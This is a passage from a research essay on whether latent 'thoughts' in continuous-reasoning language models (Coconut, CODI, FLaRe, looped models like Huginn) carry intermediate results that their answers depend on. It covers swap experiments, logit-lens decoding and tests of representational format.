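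Size alone is therefore not a good explanation. CODI on the same Llama went from 30.1% to 56.0%, and its answers followed its thoughts much more often. For the same reason, when Li and colleagues found that stronger models change their answers less, it was probably because those models can answer more of the questions without latent reasoning.

It also matters whether a model was trained to answer without latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained some models to answer immediately, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. On ProsQA, using latent thoughts changed these models' scores by no more than half a point. On GSM8K, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.9 points to a loss of 2.4, and for Coconut it was less than a point in either direction. So even on arithmetic, a Coconut model that has also been trained to answer immediately may gain almost nothing from its latent thoughts.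 The large fall that Aswal and colleagues found came from a model without this training.

Rewarding right answers can also weaken the link between thought and answer. FLaRe's last training stage raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 59.1%, but its answers then followed swapped thoughts less often, and thoughts from an unrelated question did less damage. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the chess model, which became less sensitive to disruption. Both kinds of training rewarded correct outputs regardless of how the model reached them, and a model that can recover from a bad thought gets more answers right. It is also less clear that such a model acts on its own thoughts.

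### The states inside a loop

There is less evidence of this kind about recurrent-depth models. In an earlier study, Lu and colleagues decoded the states of such a model to look for intermediate results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the study included only problems the model got right, so it can't show whether readable states are associated with correct answers.

Most experiments on looped models change the number of passes without editing the states directly. Ouali and colleagues trained a Llama model to repeat its middle layers and tested it on GSM8K with up to 64 passes. Its accuracy stopped rising at six. Further passes evidently neither improved its results nor destroyed them, as one would expect if the state had settled. The experiments with Huginn and Inkling also changed only the number of passes, so they don't show what the states contain.

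Swapping states would be harder to interpret in a model like Huginn than in Coconut. Huginn receives the text again on every pass, so if researchers replaced the state after the third pass, the next few passes might repair it. An unchanged answer therefore wouldn't show that the model wasn't using the original state. A swap after the last pass could change the answer merely because that state directly determines the next word. The most informative swap would come after the state contains an intermediate result but before it contains the next word. None of the studies discussed here has tried this.

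### Which thoughts meet both conditions

Here is how the main cases compare on the two conditions for representation, information and use.

| Model and task | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, arithmetic | All the intermediate results on about half of questions | Usually, when the thoughts are correct |
| CODI on Llama, arithmetic | All the intermediate results on 39% of questions | About two thirds of the time, when they are correct |
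| Coconut on GPT-2, arithmetic | Most or all of a solution for most right answers | Considerable, unless training also taught it to answer without thoughts |
| Coconut on Llama, arithmetic | All the intermediate results on 19% of questions | Seldom |
| Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, ProsQA | Patterns that also appear with pause tokens | Almost none |
| Chess model | Not decoded | None that affects whether moves are legal |

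FLaRe is the strongest case. When it works on the problem about Ann's brother, its thoughts should contain an equation such as "9*2=18". The equation by itself is only about numbers, but the 18 depends on Ann's age in the question, and the next step adds three years to it, so it functions as the brother's present age. It is reasonable to say that the thoughts and the question together represent that Ann's brother is 18, and that the answer depends on this. The GPT-2 Coconut may be similar, although the evidence that it has the right numbers and the evidence that it uses its thoughts come from separate experiments. CODI's thoughts clearly affect many answers, but it is less certain what they represent.

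On ProsQA, the thoughts of the fine-tuned models are idle, unlike those of the small models trained from scratch.

Even in FLaRe, the case for belief is incomplete. These experiments bear on accuracy and use, two of the four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They don't test whether a thought that represents one age for the brother also rules out other ages, or whether the same code works outside arithmetic.

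### Why a translation doesn't settle the format

If a decoder turns one of FLaRe's thoughts into "Ann's brother is 18," that does not show that the thought was a sentence written in numbers, because a decoder that has learned to write sentences will write them whatever its input. A weather forecaster can similarly describe a pressure chart in sentences, although the chart consists of curves.

FLaRe provides a good argument against inferring that a block of vectors has the format it can be translated into. Its decoder can turn the same block into a row of equations or a paragraph of English, so the inference would imply that the block has both formats at once. The English version also includes words that came only from the question, so part of its structure can't have come from the block.

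Exact recovery is better evidence, but it isn't enough either. Hwang and colleagues trained a network to compress a reasoning step into one vector, and it could reproduce at least 98.5% of steps word for word from these vectors. The vector must therefore have depended on word order, but it need not have had a separate part for each word. In Smolensky's distributed code, both names in "Ann trusts Bo" can be recovered exactly even though neither is present as a separate part.

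Training also guaranteed that the latent thoughts in the sentence models and FLaRe could be translated in some way. Hwang and colleagues rewarded their model for vectors that the decoder could turn into the correct next sentence, and FLaRe learned to produce codes that came from written solutions. Coconut and CODI had no such decoder, so the numbers found in them with the lens are more of a discovery, but they are single numbers with no sentence structure.

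To learn the format, researchers would have to alter one part of a thought and leave the rest alone. In Carmen's problem, they could try to change the 40 to 45 inside the thoughts without touching the 30. If the answer moved from 70 to 75, that would show that the two amounts can be replaced separately. To test for roles as well, they could ask how much longer Carmen spent on sudokus than on crosswords, then swap the two amounts and see whether the answer changed from 10 minutes longer to 10 minutes shorter. The studies so far have replaced whole thoughts, deleted them, or pushed them towards an answer.

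Failing to find values with the logit lens also doesn't show that the thoughts have no effect on the answer. When CODI's answer follows a thought swapped in from another question, the lens finds the relevant values in only about 40% of cases. In the rest, the thoughts that produce the other question's answer may contain the same values in a form the lens can't read, or something closer to the final answer than to any intermediate step.
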